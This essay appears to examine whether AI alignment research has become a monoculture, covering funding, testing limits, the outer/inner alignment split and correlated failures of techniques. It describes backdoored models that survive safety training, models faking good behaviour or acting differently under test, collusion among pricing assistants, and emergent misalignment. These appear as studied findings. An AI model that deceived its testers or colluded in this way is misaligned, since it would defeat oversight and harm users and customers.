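These counts don't show that researchers have settled on one way to divide the problem. Interpretability, for example, could equally help researchers who divide it into outer and inner alignment and those who divide it into intent and competence. People who survey the field also divide it differently. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, begins with teaching models the right objectives and then turns to supervising work that people cannot easily check. Other researchers separate "forward" alignment, which tries to make a system safe through training and design, from "backward" alignment, which tries to limit the damage if training fails.

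But most of these schemes describe how to make one system behave well. In a panel discussion, *Current Issues in AI Safety*, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield said that the field was "way over focused" on the single system and on matching it to someone's preferences. She argued that markets and governments work through rules that shape how many self-interested people interact, and that AI researchers should study groups of AI systems in the same way. Silva and Oduro's count supports her, since only 19 of the 2,182 safety papers they counted mainly concerned interactions among several AI systems. Hadfield wanted other work to make up a larger share of the field, without reducing the existing work.

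The concentration is therefore more like a shared framing of the problem than a shared way of dividing it. It may come from how people think about intelligence. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers who regard intelligence as a single capacity look for one unified solution to alignment, while those who regard it as many separate abilities expect to need different solutions in different settings.

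The framing also covers which harms count as safety problems. Silva and Oduro's main complaint is that safety research ignores harm to Black people. None of the safety papers named Black communities, and only 11 per cent mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of papers on AI ethics. They acknowledge that this result partly follows from their definitions, which usually put social bias under ethics. To reduce the problem, they also looked at the papers' wording, and found that only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm as a matter of safety.

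Researchers on the two sides rarely work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports that more than 80 per cent of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. Linguists and speech engineers were similarly divided in the 1990s, when each group had its own standards and little reason to correct the other's mistakes.

### Disputes about whether the field is a monoculture

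Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that produces knowledge together and shares beliefs about what matters. They examined its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. According to Silva and Oduro's summary, members share a concern with catastrophic risk, a set of methods and overlapping funding sources, and the community developed mainly outside universities, with its own vocabulary. Such a study is useful for explaining how a community recruits and keeps people, but less useful for judging whether they agree on how to solve the problem, since generative linguists also shared a vocabulary and argued fiercely.

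Members of the field have argued about this in the forum thread on intellectual diversity. One participant complained that insiders expected newcomers to accept the basic arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky before joining a discussion. If everyone learned the subject from the same few writers, they would probably make the same mistakes. A researcher replied that he had started working on safety before reading Bostrom's book and had never liked the approach of Yudkowsky's institute. Someone else said that most active researchers accept only part of what the two men wrote.

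Another forum writer said that the newer safety groups took approaches that were too similar. A commenter answered that the mathematical theories of Yudkowsky's institute and Anthropic's work on interpretability were "wildly different", and the writer conceded more than half of the point. The two complaints and the replies can all be true, because approaches can differ in method and still share an assumption. We cannot tell from the number of approaches how many would fail if that assumption were false.

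David Krueger, a machine learning professor on the same panel as Hadfield, thought that the field usually divided its talent reasonably well. He approved of investing broadly because nobody knows what will work. But he said that young researchers rush into fashionable subjects such as interpretability and move on after a couple of years, and that the field as a whole favours technical work on deep learning. He blamed the preference for technical work partly on who joins, since most people drawn to the problem have been mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists, which Messeri and Crockett would call a monoculture of knowers.

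The field has also changed direction quickly. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, work on foundations and strategy fell from 67 per cent of the events it lists for 2005–2013 to 6 per cent for 2024–2026, while technical safety work rose to about 60 per cent. This shift is evidence against lock-in, because the areas that led early on did not keep their share. But it also leaves the older theoretical work with few people to develop it. Only 37 of Silva and Oduro's safety papers concerned the mathematical foundations of agents.

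### What outer and inner alignment can miss

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the terms outer and inner alignment in 2019. An AI assistant that sets prices for a shop can illustrate the distinction's strengths. The owner wants a profitable shop that keeps its customers, but the assistant's training rewards weekly revenue. The assistant learns to add hidden fees, which raise revenue until customers leave. This is an outer alignment failure because the training objective did not capture what the owner wanted.

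Even if the owner corrects the objective, the assistant could learn the wrong lesson from it. If the best price in training was always slightly below a rival shop's price, the assistant may learn simply to undercut the rival. It would then give the goods away when the rival's website shows a price of zero by mistake. This is an inner failure, and to fix it the owner needs more varied training examples or a way to find out what the assistant has learned. Someone who knew only that the prices were bad might keep rewriting an objective that was already right.

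Now suppose ten shops each use an assistant that was given the right objective and learned it properly. Each assistant finds that price cuts make the others cut their prices too, so all ten keep prices high without any agreement. Every assistant does what its owner wants, and neither outer nor inner alignment has failed, but customers pay more. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) cites research suggesting that firms using similar pricing algorithms may keep prices high without intending to.

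A defender of the distinction could call this an outer failure on the grounds that the objective should have included the customers' interests. Outer alignment would then have to settle whose interests count, a question that a researcher who studied one assistant and its owner would have no reason to ask.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection in a 2022 essay, arguing that dividing alignment into outer and inner parts turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. In his view, a reward is a tool for shaping a system and does not have to fully describe what the designers want. If he is right, researchers could waste years looking for a perfect objective they do not need. His essay is also evidence that the distinction has not become an orthodoxy, because people inside the field openly dispute it.

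### Which mechanisms carry over from other fields

Dependence on a few funders is the mechanism that applies most clearly to alignment. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving has 43 people on its AI grant teams, so a small group influences hundreds of millions of dollars a year, much as a few ARPA officials did in the 1960s. Unlike Rosenblatt, alignment researchers can also work for AI companies, but these companies tend to adopt methods that fit the way they already train models. A researcher whose idea appeals to neither a large donor nor a company has few other sources of funding.

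Alignment also lacks a final test, at least for the systems that worry people most. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, whereas alignment researchers have to show that it will not do something. This is much harder. If a system fails once in every *N* uses, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is

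(1 − 1/N)ⁿ

For this to fall below 5 per cent, *n* has to be about three times *N*. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. Even then, the result holds only if the tests resemble real use and the system does not behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

When direct tests are hard, independent checks matter more. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations at some length. Four reported how their method performed in the worst case or under attack, and all four were on red-teaming or robustness, where such testing is the subject. None of the six papers on interpretability or training from human feedback did so.

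Ten papers are too few to describe a field, and Navaie coded them alone. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with a second coder, is under way. Still, if more than about 28 per cent of alignment papers cited independent checks, a sample of ten in which none did would be unlikely. Danchev and colleagues found that drug claims were less likely to replicate when a few authors had written most of the papers behind them, so the apparent lack of independent checks is a reasonable concern.

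Proxy measures are a danger in alignment, as they were in Alzheimer's research. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. This behaviour survived standard safety training, including training on examples designed to provoke bad behaviour. Someone who tested the models only on ordinary prompts would have concluded that they were safe. Because the experimenters planted the behaviour, the result does not show how often it would arise by itself, but it does show that a model can score well on safety tests and still be unsafe.

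Shared benchmarks could make this worse, since 94 per cent of safety papers use automated scores, which favour problems that a computer can mark. A researcher who wants to know whether an assistant gradually makes its users dependent on it would need to follow people for months. That study would be more expensive than automated tests and harder to compare with other studies.

The no-alternatives argument hardly transfers to alignment, since few alignment researchers claim that the leading methods must be right because they have no rivals. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 concluded that no existing method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. Large companies now say they want several layers of protection because they do not trust any single layer.

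A weaker version of the argument may still influence what people do. Companies can use the leading methods because they are cheap and ready, while the alternatives remain undeveloped because nobody uses them. This is closer to Hooker's hardware lottery than to Dawid's reasoning, since the methods succeed by suiting the tools already in use.

### Whether alignment techniques would fail together

Combining several techniques gives more protection than using one only if they fail for different reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail together 10 per cent of the time, and using all ten is no safer than using one.

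Alignment techniques probably share some weaknesses but not all, and even a partial overlap can greatly raise the chance that they fail together. Suppose three techniques each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and half of that risk comes from a condition that defeats all three. The chance that they all fail is about 5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if their failures were independent. Adding more techniques with the same weakness could not bring it below 5 per cent.

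Dung and Mai therefore asked which of seven techniques share which of seven weaknesses. The techniques are:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, using written rules.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue in front of a human judge.
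- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain and predict but not act.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI helpers, and a new model learns from the result.

Alignment techniques may be so expensive, or reduce performance so much, that companies will not use them. They may also fail if AI capabilities jump suddenly or go far beyond human ability, if models learn early to fake good behaviour, or if several AI systems collude. Another weakness is "emergent misalignment", a recent discovery that training a model on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. Finally, checking an answer may be no easier than producing it, and good behaviour in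 training may not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Faking | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to check | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
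| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | unclear | unclear | no | no | yes |

"Yes" means the technique has the weakness. Of the five unclear entries, Dung and Mai leave two open, and their discussion conflicts with their summary table on the other three.

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven weaknesses. They are also the cheapest techniques to add to existing models, but a company that combined all three would still be exposed to mostly the same failures. Debate and representation engineering would be a better combination, because the only weakness they clearly share is poor generalization. Dung and Mai recommend more research on whether these two can work together, since nobody has yet established that they can in the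 most capable models.

Scientist AI looks best in the table. Its one clear weakness is cost, but that alone could lead companies not to use it, and then it would provide no protection. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could develop it because they face less pressure to keep up with competitors.

The table records two researchers' judgements, not experimental results. It doesn't distinguish slight weaknesses from severe ones, and two techniques that share a weakness might still fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and safety testing, which might catch failures that all seven techniques miss. They call their analysis exploratory, but it is more useful than counting approaches because it examines whether techniques could fail together, which an effective number doesn't measure.

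Only some of the seven weaknesses fit easily into the outer and inner decomposition. If people cannot check answers well, training will reward the wrong thing, which is an outer failure. Faking and poor carry-over are inner failures. But high cost and collusion between systems do not fit easily under either heading. Someone who planned a research programme from those two headings alone could easily overlook them, although two of the seven techniques clearly fail on cost and at least three on collusion.

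### AI systems that do alignment research

AI systems could make the field more uniform by giving every researcher the same advice. In a simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues, each of 100 research teams had 20 decisions to make, and an AI system could advise on ten of them. In the simplest version, the system advised every team to copy those ten decisions from whichever team was doing best. This reduced the variety of strategies by about a quarter on average.

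Copying gave the teams a quick early gain. Teams that could explore only five of the 20 decisions without help often kept a small advantage, but teams that could explore 15 often ended up worse off than if they had never used the system, because they stopped exploring too soon. An expert field therefore had more to lose from uniform advice than a field of beginners.

Fazelpour and colleagues also tried a system that suggested the best single change for each team's situation. It worked better still when the teams spent their effort on the ten decisions that the system could not advise on. In alignment, AI systems will probably be most useful for experiments with automatic scores. The simulation suggests that people should spend more time on questions without such scores, such as whether a test resembles real use or whether a way of dividing the problem leaves something out. But the simulated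 problems were abstract, and the personalised system always identified the best next change, which no real system does.

Another danger is that AI systems may overlook the same mistakes, as the correlated errors found by Kim and colleagues suggest. Jo and colleagues retested this kind of evidence on two large sets of multiple-choice results, covering 72 and 451 models. After they accounted for differences in question difficulty, which make even otherwise unrelated models fail together, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

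But their second experiment weakened this reassuring result. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models did not seem to share errors, although they probably have similar designs and training data. The shared errors appeared only when models from other companies were added for comparison. The method treats questions as hard if every model in the sample fails them, so it can miss a blind spot shared across a monoculture when the sample includes no models from outside it.

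For safety, how often models fail together matters more than why. Suppose half of all questions are easy, and each of two models gets 5 per cent of them wrong. The other half are hard, and each model gets 55 per cent wrong. Each model is then wrong 30 per cent of the time. If one model checks the other and misses a mistake whenever it would have got the question wrong itself, it will miss about 51 per cent of the other's mistakes, not the 30 per cent its own error rate suggests. This happens even though the models' errors are independent among questions of the same difficulty.

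Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers shows the problem on a small scale. One language model sorted the papers, and a model from another company re-sorted a sample. Where the two disagreed, one of the researchers decided, siding with the original model in 73 per cent of cases. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it cannot catch a paper that both models put in the same wrong category. A laboratory that used AI systems both to produce and to review safety research would have the same difficulty, with much more at stake.

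AI systems could also make the field more varied. With capable AI assistants, a small group might work out the consequences of a neglected way of dividing the problem, which once would have taken a large group. But Hao and colleagues found that scientists use AI mostly where there is plenty of data, which suggests that this will not happen automatically. Someone would have to fund AI work on subjects without ready-made scores.

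### Where the comparison with other fields is weak

Alignment research is much younger and smaller than the fields used here as warnings. Amyloid researchers had decades to fill grant panels and journals, whereas most people in alignment arrived within the last few years and can still change subject easily. Funding is also growing, and the amyloid case suggests that a rising budget makes it easier to fund other ideas. But Zollman's simulations suggest that variety is most valuable before a group has settled on a method, so a young field has more reason to protect it.

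Researchers can also test existing models, which makes alignment unlike string theory. For example, in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, which few people had expected. Their ordinary experiment exposed a gap in standard safety training within a few years of its adoption. Such experiments can refute claims about present models, but they are weaker evidence about future systems that may be able to recognise a test. The comparison with string theory therefore becomes more apt the further ahead one looks.

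A shared way of dividing the problem has benefits too. Terms such as outer and inner alignment let a researcher say quickly which failure a technique addresses, and let others point out what it leaves uncovered. Dung and Mai could compare seven techniques only because researchers had already named most of the weaknesses. If every group divided the problem differently, researchers would find it harder to notice when two groups were making the same mistake.

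Time may also be short, which is the strongest reason to concentrate effort. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and ten years. The leading approach has a 50 per cent chance of working and a rival has a 30 per cent chance. If each approach needs 800 people to finish in time, researchers who split evenly would finish neither, so everyone should back the leader. If each needs only 500, the field can finish both. The chance that at least one works is 65 per cent if their prospects are independent, but it stays at 50 per cent if the rival can work only when the leader does.

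Nobody knows how many people an approach to alignment needs, and theoretical work may need far fewer than work that involves training large models. But the case for backing only one approach was stronger in 2022, when the field had about 400 people, than it is now.
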